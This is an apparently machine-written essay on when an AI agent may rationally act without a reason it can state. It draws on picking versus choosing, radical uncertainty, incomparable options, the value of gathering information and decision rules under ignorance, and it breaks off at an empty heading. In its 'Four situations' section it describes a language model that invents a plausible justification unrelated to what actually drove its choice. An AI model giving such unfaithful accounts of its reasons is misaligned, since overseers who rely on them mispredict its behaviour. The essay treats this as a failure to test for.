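# When It Is Rational for an AI System to Act Without Reasons It Can State

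## What it means to act without a reason one can state

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options, given what it wants and believes. Its textbook problems give the agent enough information to rank the options, but in practice an agent sometimes has to act without enough information to do so. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have long argued about what it is rational for a person or government office to do in that case. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a trained language model, that take actions as well as answer questions. When an AI agent can't state a reason for an action, it may have had no reason to prefer that action, or it may have had one that nobody can extract from it. The people responsible for the agent have to deal with these two cases differently.

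Suppose a county has one mobile clinic, a bus with a doctor and a nurse aboard, and an AI agent schedules it. Tonight the bus can go to the north valley or the south valley, but the drive is too long for it to visit both. Fuel, road and staffing are the same either way, and nobody has a usable survey of which valley needs the clinic more. If the bus stays in the garage, nobody gets treated. The agent sends it north, and a member of the county board asks why it chose north.

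### First-order and second-order reasons

Philosophers use "reason" here to mean a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Patients in the north valley will see a doctor tonight, which is a reason to send the bus there. But that doesn't answer the board member, because patients in the south valley would have seen a doctor if the bus had gone there instead.

*Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (Vermeule, 2017) distinguishes first-order from second-order reasons. A first-order reason justifies choosing one option over the others available. A second-order reason is a reason to choose some option, even if nothing favours any one of them. The agent had a strong second-order reason to send the bus somewhere but no first-order reason to send it north.

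Whether a fact is a first-order or second-order reason depends on the options the agent is comparing. "Patients get treated" is a first-order reason against leaving the bus in the garage, but only a second-order reason when the choice is between the valleys. So the agent's first-order reasons cut three options to two but could not decide between those two.

### Risk and radical uncertainty

The agent's first-order reasons ran out because it had no basis for judging how likely each valley was to be the needier one. Suppose the bus can treat 30 patients in the needier valley and 10 in the other, and let *p* be the probability that the north is needier. Sending the bus north then treats 10 + 20*p* patients on average, and sending it south treats 30 − 20*p*, so north is better whenever *p* is above one half. If a survey supported *p* = 0.7, the agent could expect to treat 24 patients in the north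 and 16 in the south, and that difference would be a first-order reason to go north. The choice could still turn out wrong, but the agent would be facing risk, which means that it would have probabilities to work with.

Without the survey, the evidence supports no particular value of *p*, and the agent can't even tell whether it is above or below one half. This is radical uncertainty, which economists often call Knightian, after Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). In a 1937 article that Vermeule quotes, John Maynard Keynes gave the examples of the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. "We simply do not know," he wrote, and added that the need to act makes practical people behave as though they had done the calculation.

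Bayesian decision theorists would object that a rational agent always has some *p*, if only a rough one. Vermeule thinks such numbers are unwarranted on many regulatory questions, but he doesn't object to readers putting his argument in Bayesian terms. The clinic case doesn't depend on whether the agent has a *p* either, because if the agent had simply made up a *p* of 0.6, it could hardly offer that number to the board as its reason.

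A survey would also leave one kind of doubt unresolved. It might show many mild cases in the north and a few grave ones in the south, and the agent's designers might not know which should come first. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, an article on human and machine judges, Cox (2026) calls this normative uncertainty, which is doubt about what one ought to do that can remain even when one knows all the facts.

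### Picking, and two senses of "arbitrary"

Sending the bus north on these terms is picking, which means selecting an option without a first-order reason for it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 paper. By their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences over the options determine which one they take. Ullmann-Margalit's later essay *Opting* gives an example of picking in which a guest is offered a bowl of identical sweets, may take only one, and would rather have one than none. People do take a sweet in such cases, though Leibniz held that no choice is possible there because choice must have some reason. Ullmann-Margalit also warns that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by the balance of reasons, not the size of the stakes.

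The sweets are the same as far as the guest cares, so more information about them would be worthless. But the valleys probably differ. One may need the clinic bus badly, and the agent can't tell which, so surveying them first could help many more patients. An agent that picks under radical uncertainty therefore has to consider whether it should have looked harder first, which the guest never has to do.

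*The Concept of Picking* uses "picking" more narrowly, to mean selection by a causal process unrelated to reasons, and distinguishes it from acting on a hunch and from tossing a coin. The wider use, which includes coin tosses, is more useful for AI agents because the board mainly wants to know whether anything favoured north. In either sense, a pick has a cause, such as a random number or "north" being first in the list of options.

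Many people would call the agent's decision arbitrary, which can mean two things here. A decision is first-order arbitrary if the decision maker had no first-order reason for it. It is legally arbitrary if a court could set it aside as unreasoned or unreasonable. The trip north is first-order arbitrary by construction, but that doesn't settle whether it is legally arbitrary. Vermeule argues that courts should defer to American government agencies when an agency must choose without a first-order reason. A decision made for a reason can still be legally arbitrary. If a human scheduler had sent the bus north because a board member's mother lives there, a judge might well throw the decision out.

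### What counts as a model's reason

So far, "reason" has meant something that supports a decision, but it can also mean whatever brought the decision about. Cox points out that people who ask "why is that the decision?" want both. They want to know which features and logic actually went into the decision (the operative reasons), and they want to be given reasons to accept it (the justifying reasons). An explanation is faithful if the reasons it states are the operative ones.

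Suppose instead that the clinic agent tells the board that the north valley has more residents over seventy. This may be true and a decent justification, but if the residents' ages had no influence on the agent's output, they are not why the bus went north. Cox doubts that human judges are in a much better position. A judge who is unsure what she ought to do, and handles that doubt rationally, will often write an opinion that leaves out part of how she reached the result.

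Cox concedes that it is a bit anthropomorphic to speak of a machine's operative reasons, but the term has a plain enough meaning. A trained model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, through the adjustment of a very large set of internal numbers, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its operative reasons are the features of the input on which its output depends. To find out whether the road report was one of them, we can change only the road report and run the model again. If the bus now goes south, the road report was operative. The test can miss a feature if another feature would have been enough by itself. By this definition, the position of "north" in a list can be an operative reason. That sounds odd, because a position in a list doesn't count in favour of anything, but the board would want to know if the model's output depended on it.

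Researchers can run the same kind of test inside a model. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a probe, a separate small program, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, but it might have reconstructed the board from a record of the moves that the model stored but never used. So the researchers edited the internal activity that represented a square. The model's predicted moves changed, in some cases to moves that were illegal on the real board, which showed that its output depended on its internal version of the board.

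A language model's choice can also depend on chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and a sampling procedure usually draws one at random. If "north" and "south" come out nearly even, the input explains why they were so close, but the bus went north because of the random draw. Running the model again on the same input might send it south.

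### Whether machines act for reasons at all

Many philosophers would deny that any of this amounts to acting for a reason. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes a reason why someone did something from a reason for which they did it. Oversleeping can be a reason why someone missed a lecture without being a reason for which they missed it, since they never treated it as a point in favour of staying away. On similar grounds, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, objected that even an autonomous weapon whose moral decisions were as good as a human soldier's would decide matters of life and death without being able to act for the right reasons. They allowed that other considerations, such as fewer mistakes, could outweigh the objection. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies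 that ordinary soldiers are only likely to act for the right reason, and that a weapon incapable of acting for a wrong one is morally preferable to them. This reply applies less well to trained models, because a scheduling agent that learned from the records of dispatchers with cousins in the north valley can produce output that depends on the same things theirs did, even though it has no cousins there itself.

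Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, extends the denial to current language models, including those that write out intermediate steps before answering. Keshet argues that selecting the most likely or most consistent candidate is not recognising a reason as a reason, and that random sampling adds variation but not authorship. *Against Coercion* (2026) counters that responsiveness to reasons can be weak and still count, and that current models arguably show some. The county doesn't have to settle this dispute. Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which Keshet says stays with the people who design, deploy and use the system, and Keshet accepts that people can judge a model's outputs as correct or appropriate. Those people still need to know which features led the system to move the bus, and the tests for that work whichever view is right.

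Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that humans and machines differ in what they can do when reasons run out. They use Ruth Chang's example of someone choosing between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. If weighing all the given reasons doesn't settle the choice, that person can commit to a secret love of sequins and thereby make it a reason for the trapeze. Swanepoel and Corks argue that AI systems cannot create reasons this way with their current methods of breaking ties. They may be right, but the clinic does not seem to lose anything by it, because a county would hardly want its scheduling software to choose the north valley by committing itself to it, even if people may settle their own careers by deciding what to care about.

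### Four situations that look alike

The board member sees a bus in the north valley and, at most, a few sentences from the agent. Quite different histories could have led to these same observations.

The agent may have run out of first-order reasons, as in the original story. Asking it again why it preferred north is then useless and possibly harmful, because a language model pressed for an answer may well make one up. The agent can still honestly give a second-order explanation of why the bus had to leave tonight, why nothing favoured either valley, and how it then chose north. The board can check each of those claims, and it can pay for a survey before the next trip.

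The agent may also have had good grounds that nobody can put into words. Suppose it learned from ten years of trips, and some pattern across pharmacy orders, weather and phone calls pushes its output towards the valley where more patients turn up. This is tacit judgement, the kind people credit to an experienced nurse who can tell that a patient is about to get worse but can't say how. It would be false to explain the choice by saying that nothing favoured either valley, and replacing the agent with a coin would mean fewer patients were seen. The board should check the agent's record to see whether it finds the needier valley more often than a coin would.

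It is worse if the agent gives a reason that did not determine its choice, a failure that researchers have measured in language models. Suppose the agent sends the bus to the north valley and says it did so because more elderly people live there, but sends the bus south when someone swaps the order of the two options in its input. Even if the agent has a good track record and the stated reason would have been a respectable one, the board will use the explanation to predict what the agent does next week, and will get it wrong. The remedy is to test the explanation against the agent's behaviour before relying on it.

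Finally, someone may know the reasons and withhold them. Cox cites *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer invoked trade secrecy and did not disclose how the program calculates its scores. The county's software supplier could do the same with its scheduling formula. Probing the model would then be a roundabout way to get an answer that someone at the company could give. The board has to decide whether the secrecy is justified, as it might be if the reason were one household's medical history. If it isn't justified, the board must insist on disclosure, if necessary to an inspector who keeps the details confidential.

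These situations can also occur together. The board is most likely to miss a pick that the agent then justifies with an invented reason, a habit Keynes noticed in practical people. If the agent picks north and then reports that the north valley has the greater need, the board has no cause to suspect a guess, so nobody orders the survey.

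## Checking that the reasons have run out

If the agent picks a valley too soon, it will sometimes miss a reason that a phone call would have revealed, but searching too long keeps the bus in the garage. So before it picks, the agent should work out why it has found no reason to favour either valley. The two trips may be equally good, nobody may be able to rank them even with all the facts, or the agent may lack a fact that it could get. Looking for more facts will help only in the third case.

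### When picking is rational

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser (1977) argued that picking is rational in three kinds of case, which Ben-Menahem illustrates in *Changing one's mind* (2020). In the first, a shopper takes a can of pickles off a supermarket shelf, and any other can would have done just as well. In the second, someone may open one of two doors that look the same, and one of them has a treasure behind it. The choice matters a great deal, but nothing visible tells the doors apart. In the third, a traveller books a hotel without comparing the alternatives in detail. There may well be reasons to prefer one hotel, but finding them would take more time and effort than the traveller wants to spend.

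The clinic agent will meet all of these cases. Two pumps at the depot sell the same fuel, so they are like the cans. Without a survey, the valleys are like the doors. Two roads to the north valley may differ by a few minutes, and the agent may not bother to work out which is quicker. It should give the board a different account in each case. It can report that the pumps were the same, but it can report only that it knew of no reason to prefer one valley to the other. It should admit that it didn't compare the roads, because "nothing favoured either road" could easily be false.

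Some philosophers have doubted that exact ties occur. In the puzzle of Buridan's ass, a starving donkey stands midway between two equal bales of hay, and one response is that the bales must differ somehow, perhaps by a weight too small to notice. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, answers that an experimenter can tell a shopper the weights of two soup cans to any number of decimal places, and the shopper will still face a tie once the weights match or she stops caring about the difference.

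Two computed scores almost never match exactly, so designers have to decide how small a difference their agent should ignore. Suppose a model rates the north valley's need at 0.5012 and the south's at 0.5009, and its ratings are typically off by 0.05. The difference is much smaller than the typical error, so it gives the agent no reason to go north. The agent should treat scores as tied when they differ by less than a margin based on the model's measured error.

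Champagne also thinks it makes no difference whether someone is stuck between two soup cans or between a can and a banana, as long as they want both equally. But a person can be stuck between two things without wanting them equally, so this condition needs checking.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose the county does have a survey. Forty people in the north valley have minor infections, four in the south have failing hearts, and the bus can treat everyone in whichever valley it visits. From these figures, the board can't say that either trip is better, but that doesn't show that the trips are equally good. A contributor to *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1977), the issue of Social Research that carried *Picking and Choosing*, noted that theorists routinely add indifference to preference just to make the ranking complete.

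The board can test whether the two trips are equally good by imagining two more patients with minor infections in the north. The new northern trip is plainly better than the old one. If the old one was as good as the southern trip, the new one must be better than the southern trip too. If the board still can't rank the new northern trip against the southern one, the original trips were not equally good.

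Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets this out as an argument about any options A and B:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, B could take A's place in step 2, and A+ would be better than B. That contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equally good.

Options that pass through all four steps are incomparable in the sense used here, since neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz, who defended the idea in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called this insensitivity to small improvements the mark of incommensurability. Chang uses "incommensurable" only for values that share no unit of measurement, and such values can sometimes still be ranked. For example, no unit measures both a slice of apple pie and a lifetime achievement, but the achievement clearly adds more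 to a person's life.

A sceptic can say that one of the trips is better and the board can't tell which. Chang answers with a case where the chooser is the authority. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. A dollop of whipped cream improves the pie, and they still find neither tastier. If one dollop makes too small a difference to notice, the example can use more cream and some cinnamon. Since the question is only what tastes better to this person right now, there is little they could fail to know. That seems right about dessert, but it is less conclusive about infections and hearts, where the board has no such authority. Chang extends the point to those cases by arguing that people can be confident enough for practical purposes that neither option is better.

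The test therefore rules out a tie but does not by itself establish incomparability. An agent with no survey might learn that the north has two more patients than it thought and still be just as unsure where the need is greater. To distinguish incomparability from missing information, the agent's designers can ask whether the board would still be stuck if it had every relevant fact, in which case a survey won't help.

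Many AI agents have to rank any two options, even if only as equal. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains that designers commonly have an agent combine several objectives into one score by giving each a weight. If the clinic agent counts one heart patient as ten infections, it scores the original trips at 40 each. If the northern trip then gains two infections, the agent goes north. It will truthfully report that the north scored higher, but whoever chose the number ten decided the ranking. Wang describes self-driving cars that choose a path this way, weighing safety, comfort and progress with weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. Nobody claims that those weights express a defensible view about who should bear which risks.

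Another method, Pareto optimisation, discards only the options that some other option matches or beats on every objective. This leaves more than one option but doesn't identify which choices among them are hard. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The method keeps both options because neither matches or beats the other on every objective, though no one would find the choice hard.

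An agent can do better by keeping a range of weights. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes theories on which an agent prefers one option only if every acceptable way of scoring them ranks it higher. Suppose the board members could accept any weight from 8 to 15 infections per heart patient. The four heart patients in the south then count for 32 to 60 infections. Both 40 and 42 infections fall inside that range, so the agent has no preference in either case. With 61 infections, the north ranks higher on every acceptable weight, and the agent has a first-order reason to go there. The board still has to supply the range, but it may find that easier than agreeing on exactly 10.

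Language models complicate this because they can discuss conflicting objectives and describe a choice as hard. Wang warns against treating such a description as the model's own choice between real options. Rerunning the model many times with the small improvement would be more informative, because it would show how far the model's selections move. If two extra infections swing nearly every run to the north, the model is treating the trips as close to tied, even if it writes that the decision is hard.

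### Parity and commitment

Chang thinks options like these can be compared after all. In addition to "better", "worse" and "equally good", she proposes a fourth relation, "on a par". When one option is better, the difference favours it. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, there is a difference, but it favours neither. Chang expects this when options are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, like a career in law and a career in philosophy.

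She cares about the label because she thinks it determines what a rational agent should do. A person may flip a coin between equally good options. If two options could not be compared at all, there would be no rational basis for choosing between them, and a person could only "plump" for one. She thinks neither is a fitting way for a rational person to choose a career. If the careers are on a par, she argues, that person can do what the would-be trapeze artist did with sequins, and commit to, say, the intellectual excitement of philosophy. She thinks it is also rational to just drift into one.

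Raz had a different explanation of how people choose when their reasons don't settle the matter. In his example, someone must choose between a pear and a banana that are incomparable, and happens to want the pear. Raz held that this want is not one of the reasons being compared, but that it still makes taking the pear rational. Chang objects that this counts the want only when it is convenient. If the want matters, it should have counted from the start, and then the pear was better all along. If it didn't matter at the start, bringing it in later changes the choice.

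Commitment faces a similar objection. Before committing, the undecided graduate has no more reason to commit to intellectual excitement than to the financial security of law. If there were such a reason, the careers wouldn't be on a par. So the graduate selects a commitment without a first-order reason, which is picking. Chang can reply that a commitment is a source of reasons and doesn't need a reason behind it, and that people would be slaves to their reasons if they couldn't commit without one. That may explain why the graduate has a reason for philosophy afterwards, but not why the graduate made this commitment rather than the other.

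Kay, in *When Reasons Run Out*, describes picking in a way that fits the objection well, although Kay sets views like Chang's aside. Kay considers someone who believes that liking an option gives no reason to choose it, but goes by her likings whenever her reasons don't settle the matter. This person uses "I just feel like vanilla today" as others use "the coin landed heads", to avoid getting stuck. Kay ends up wanting more than this, because it would be odd for someone who likes vanilla and detests chocolate to treat those attitudes as a mere coin. On the view Kay prefers, rationality permits people to go by what they favour when their reasons don't settle the matter, even though favouring an option isn't a reason to choose it.

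Even so, many people would feel that something had gone wrong if the board flipped a coin between forty infections and four failing hearts. *Incommensurability and Agency* notes that house hunters keep agonising after concluding that the remaining houses can't be ranked, and Tenenbaum, in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, argues that several theories of incommensurability fail to explain why such choices are hard. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) suggests a different explanation, which is that besides the reasons for each option there can be a "reason to choose", which may come from the choice itself and not from any of the options. This resembles a second-order reason, but it bears on how one selects as well as on whether one must. The board might owe it to the patients to decide by deliberating, even if it finds nothing that favours either valley.

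Commitment also has a practical use that the objection doesn't undermine. If the board adopts a policy of treating the most serious cases first, the agent has a first-order reason to go south tonight and on every similar night, and residents can hold the board to the policy. This holds even if the board had no better reason for that policy than for its opposite. But the board should make the commitment. Swanepoel and Corks doubted that current AI systems can make one, and Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that Chang's proposal does not apply to robots' choices. Chang expects human and machine values to diverge if no human commits, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*.

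### Incomparable prizes in closed boxes

An agent can be unable to rank two outcomes and still have a reason to prefer one gamble over another. Caspar Hare drew attention to this with a puzzle that grew out of *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). In Doody's version, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets a ski trip voucher and which gets a beach holiday voucher. The larger box also gets $20. The player can't see how the coin landed, has no preference between the holidays, and would still have none if either came with an extra $20.

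| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box with $20 | Ski trip and $20 | Beach holiday and $20 |
| Larger box without $20 | Ski trip | Beach holiday |
| Regular box | Beach holiday | Ski trip |

The larger box offers the same chances of the same holidays plus $20, so it seems obvious that the player should take it. But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between a ski trip with $20 and a beach holiday, and the player has no preference between them. The same is true if it landed tails. The player can therefore be certain of not preferring what is in the larger box, which makes it unclear why rationality would require taking it.

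Doody shows that one can't accept both lines of thought. Without the $20, the two boxes offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so it seems the player should be indifferent between them. The larger box is better with the $20 than without it, however the coin landed. If the larger box without the $20 is exactly as good as the regular box, then the larger box with the $20 is better than the regular box. That contradicts the principle that nobody is required to prefer an option when they know they won't prefer its outcome. Anyone who allows incomparable prizes has to give up one of these steps.

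Francis and Gustafsson (2025) give up the principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Its defenders say that people may adopt the attitude they know they would have with full information. Francis and Gustafsson reply with an example in which a coin toss decides which of two gambles pays a slightly better version of the same prize. People who don't know how the coin landed should be indifferent between the gambles, even though they know that they would prefer one of them with full information.

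They also look at what the player cares about. The prizes could be careers as a lawyer and a poet instead of the holidays, with an extra $1 of salary instead of the $20. Being a poet is more fulfilling, but being a lawyer pays better. Across heads and tails, fulfilment and the ordinary salaries each favour the two gambles equally, so only the extra dollar is left, and it favours the sweetened gamble.

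Francis and Gustafsson's more formal argument starts from prizes that everyone can rank. Someone offered an apple on heads and poison on tails should not mind swapping the two, since the chances stay the same. The same holds for an orange and poison. They prove that someone who doesn't mind either of these swaps shouldn't mind swapping an apple and an orange, even if that person can't rank the two fruits. The proof assumes that preferences are transitive and that, when comparing two gambles, one may ignore any state in which they give the same prize. It follows that the boxes would be equally good without the $20, so the box with the $20 is better. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also defends comparing the gambles by their chances.

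Doody points out that someone who thinks attitudes should match how the actual outcomes compare will reject the swapping at the start. But designers have another reason to side with Francis and Gustafsson. Over a thousand independent rounds, an agent that always takes the larger box collects about 500 ski trips, 500 beach holidays and $20,000, while one that always takes the regular box collects about the same holidays and no money.

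Suppose the clinic agent has to book one of two visiting slots, and a regional hospital draws lots to decide which slot gets a surgeon and which gets a psychiatrist. One slot is half an hour longer. The agent should book the longer slot, even if it can't rank a surgeon against a psychiatrist. The bus trip is different as long as nobody knows how likely either valley is to be the needier one.

### Whether more information is worth its price

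When a missing fact would settle the choice, the agent has to consider what it would give up to get that fact. In a more extreme version of the clinic's problem, the agent can treat 100 patients tonight if it chooses the right valley and none if it chooses the wrong one. If it doesn't know which valley is right and tosses a fair coin, it will choose correctly half the time and treat 50 patients on average. That average doesn't depend on any guess about which valley is right, because the coin is equally likely to pick either.

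The county could survey both valleys first, but the delay would mean helping 30 fewer patients, whichever valley the bus then visits. If the survey finds the right valley with probability *q*, the clinic can expect to help 100*q* − 30 patients. That is more than the 50 expected from a coin flip only if *q* is greater than 0.8. With a survey that is right three times in four, the clinic would help five fewer patients, on average, than if the county flipped a coin.

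The answer changes if the same survey can guide more than one trip. Suppose the same valley will be needier for *n* nights and the survey delays only the first trip. The clinic expects to reach 100*qn* − 30 patients with the survey and 50*n* if it tosses a coin each night, so the survey is worth doing if *q* is greater than 0.5 + 0.3/*n*. For ten nights the threshold falls to 0.53. An agent that considers each night separately could toss coins for months when almost any survey would have been worth doing.

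The delay a survey causes matters as much as its accuracy. Even a perfect survey would raise the expected number treated on one night from 50 to 100, so no survey is worth a delay that would leave 50 or more patients untreated. The agent can apply that limit without knowing *q*. A court reviewing a county's decision might ask for more or less investigation than this calculation justifies, but that is a separate question.

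### Deciding how long to decide

Usually, however, nobody knows *q*. The county could run a pilot to find out how accurate the survey is, but the pilot would also take time, and nobody knows how reliable it would be. Deciding whether to investigate the pilot's reliability raises the same problem again. The economist Sidney Winter made this objection in the 1960s to the theory that firms maximise profit. To buy the most profitable amount of information, a firm would have to know what further information is worth, and finding that out also costs money.

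The regress also threatens the ordinary idea of a rational decision. Ullmann-Margalit, following the social theorist Jon Elster, says that an ideal explanation of a rational choice traces it to the person's desires and to beliefs formed on the optimal amount of evidence. Elster pointed out that people often can't know how much evidence is optimal until they have gathered it. Champagne makes a related objection to theorists who attribute every apparent tie to missing data, arguing that people always act on partial information and have no standard for when to stop collecting more.

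Not all economists have considered the regress fatal. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991), Barton Lipman treated the endless series of questions as a single mathematical problem and gave conditions under which it has a solution. His result helps answer the charge that the idea is incoherent, but it does not give the clinic agent a way to find the solution before the bus has to leave. Winter himself thought that firms work by routines and that competition eliminates many of the bad ones, which would explain how an organisation can search sensibly without calculating the best amount of search.

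A more modest reply is that the further questions may matter less and less. Suppose the county considers every value of *q* between 0.5 and 1 equally likely. The average is 0.75, so without a pilot the agent should toss the coin. A perfect pilot would reveal a *q* above 0.8 in 40% of cases, and in those cases the survey would on average help 10 more patients than the coin. The pilot would therefore help at most four more patients on average, and investigating the pilot can't add more than that. If each inquiry means that even a few fewer patients are helped, the agent should stop almost at once.

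This reply relies on probabilities for *q*, and under radical uncertainty the county has no basis for those. Even without them, the agent can rule out some pilots. A perfect survey would let it help 70 patients after the delay, 20 more than the coin would, so no pilot can be worthwhile if 20 or more patients would miss out on help because of it. But if only two would miss out, the agent can't decide this way whether to run the pilot. It then needs a rule for unknown probabilities or a cut-off that its designers set in advance. The designers may have no proof that their cut-off is the best one, but over many trips they can find out whether a different one would have helped more patients.

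### When AI agents stop, search or ask

Language-model agents face the same problem each time they could think longer, look something up or ask the user. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied 4,018 attempts by such agents to fix software bugs. They scored each attempt by how much the agent kept reasoning when it could have run the code to see what happened. Attempts with higher scores tended to do worse. When they used the score to select the less overthought of several attempts, performance improved by almost 30% and computing costs fell by 43%. The correlation alone doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, since a difficult bug could produce both. But for a software agent, a test run is often a quick survey with a high *q*, and more reasoning is a poor substitute for it.

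Knowing that something is missing is also easier than knowing what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact and had them choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. The models did well on school mathematics, but on logic and planning problems they chose the right question only 40 to 50% of the time. They often failed even when they could solve the complete version of the problem. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do much better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a good problem solver will also ask good questions. An agent that asks the board about fuel when it needed to ask about pharmacy orders delays acting without getting any closer to a reason.

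Training can improve this. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded a model for how much each reply contributed to the rest of a simulated conversation, rather than for how good the reply looked by itself. The model can then get credit for a clarifying question that helps later in the conversation. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The time saved matters here because a model could also learn to ask about everything, which would waste the user's time.

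These methods assume that the user has the missing fact. If the options are incomparable, the agent has to ask for a decision instead, and should say so. In the interview *Ruth Chang* (Cherwell, 2026), Chang argues that AI systems must learn to recognise hard choices and present them to people, because forcing a ranking on such options distorts the values at stake. Wang agrees that failing to recognise them is a problem but thinks that a human in the loop is not enough in many settings. A self-driving car has to select a path at every time step and can't wait for a passenger to deliberate. The clinic agent usually has a few hours. It can ask the board in the afternoon whether patients with infections or patients with failing hearts come first. If the board hasn't answered by the time the bus must leave, the agent can pick a valley and record that the board still has to decide.

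## Choosing a decision rule when probabilities are unknown

Sometimes the agent has to act before anyone can find the missing fact or make the decision for it. Its designers can prepare for this by giving it a decision rule, a formula that selects an option based on the possible outcomes of each. Several well-known rules require no evidence about how likely the outcomes are. But these rules often select different options, so by choosing a rule, the designers make part of the agent's choice in advance.

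### Four rules and four plans

Suppose a disease has reached the county, and the agent must commit the bus to one of four plans for the week. The outbreak may spread mainly through schools, the market, farms or care homes, and nobody knows how likely each pattern is. The table shows how many patients, in tens, each plan would treat. The numbers come from a textbook example usually credited to the mathematician John Milnor.

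| | Schools | Market | Farms | Care homes | Average | Worst | Best | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Plan 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Plan 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the number that plan *a* treats under pattern *s*. The four rules are:

- Equal probabilities, or the Laplace rule: treat all *n* patterns as equally likely and select the plan with the highest average, (1/*n*) × Σ *u*(*a*, *s*), summing over the patterns.
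- Maximin, which Abraham Wald proposed: select the plan with the highest worst case, min *u*(*a*, *s*).
- The Hurwicz rule, after the economist Leonid Hurwicz: put a weight α between 0 and 1 on the best case and the rest on the worst, and select the plan with the highest α × max *u*(*a*, *s*) + (1 − α) × min *u*(*a*, *s*).
- Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed: work out how far each plan falls short of the best plan for each pattern, max *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*), where *b* ranges over all the plans. Then select the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest.

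Assigning equal probabilities selects plan 1, and maximin selects plan 2, the only plan that treats anyone if the disease spreads through farms. The Hurwicz scores for plans 1 to 4 are 2α, 1, 4α and 3α, so plan 3 scores highest when α is above 1/4. Minimax regret selects plan 4, which never falls more than 10 patients short of the best plan. Plan 2 could fall 30 short if the disease spreads through the market.

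An agent free to choose its rule after seeing this table could justify any of the four plans, so designers should fix the rule before they know which plan it selects.

### What each rule gets wrong

One way to choose between the rules is to list general conditions, or axioms, that a sensible rule should satisfy and check which rules satisfy them, as Milnor (1951) did in *Games Against Nature*. Four such conditions are enough to show what is odd about each rule.

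Splitting a pattern in two should make no difference if each plan does as well in one half as in the other. Suppose someone divides the market pattern into a covered market and a cattle market, and each plan would treat the same number of patients in either. The agent now has five patterns. Plan 3 averages 1.6 and plan 1 averages 1.4, so the equal-probabilities rule switches to plan 3. If someone had instead divided farms into dairy, pig and poultry farms, the rule would have switched to plan 2. Neither split adds any information about the outbreak. The other three rules pass this test, because repeating a column changes no plan's best case, worst case or largest regret.

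A bonus that arrives whatever the agent does should not affect the choice either. Suppose a neighbouring county promises to treat 20 extra patients if the disease spreads through farms, and 10 extra if it spreads through care homes. In each case, the difference between the plans stays the same. But plan 1 now guarantees treatment for at least 20 patients and plan 2 for only 10, so maximin switches to plan 1. The Hurwicz rule, with a weight of 0.4 on the best case, also switches.

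Minimax regret fails a different test, which is that adding a plan the agent won't select shouldn't change how it ranks the others. Suppose a fifth plan would treat 40 patients if the disease spreads through schools and none otherwise. Its largest regret is 4, so the agent rejects it. But adding it raises every other plan's regret in the schools column. Plan 4's largest regret rises to 3 while plan 1's stays at 2, so the agent switches to plan 1.

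Minimax regret can produce preferences that form a cycle. Suppose plan X yields 0, 1 and 2 under three patterns, plan Y yields 1, 2 and 0, and plan Z yields 2, 0 and 1. If only X and Y are available, the maximum regret is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so the rule favours X. In the same way, it favours Y over Z and Z over X. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives another example.

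Finally, if one plan does at least as well as another under every pattern and better under some, the agent should prefer it. Equal probabilities passes this test, but maximin and the Hurwicz rule fail because they ignore results between the best and worst cases. They would rank plan 3 equally with a plan that treated 40 patients under every pattern except farms. Minimax regret also fails, since it would rank plan 4 equally with a version that also treated 10 patients in care homes.

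| | Ignores splitting | Ignores bonuses | Ignores added plans | Counts every improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hurwicz rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes | No | No |

One way to try to repair maximin is to compare the second-worst cases when the worst cases tie, and so on upwards. Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that this version's ranking of options can change when one state of nature is split into several.

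### Why only the extremes are left

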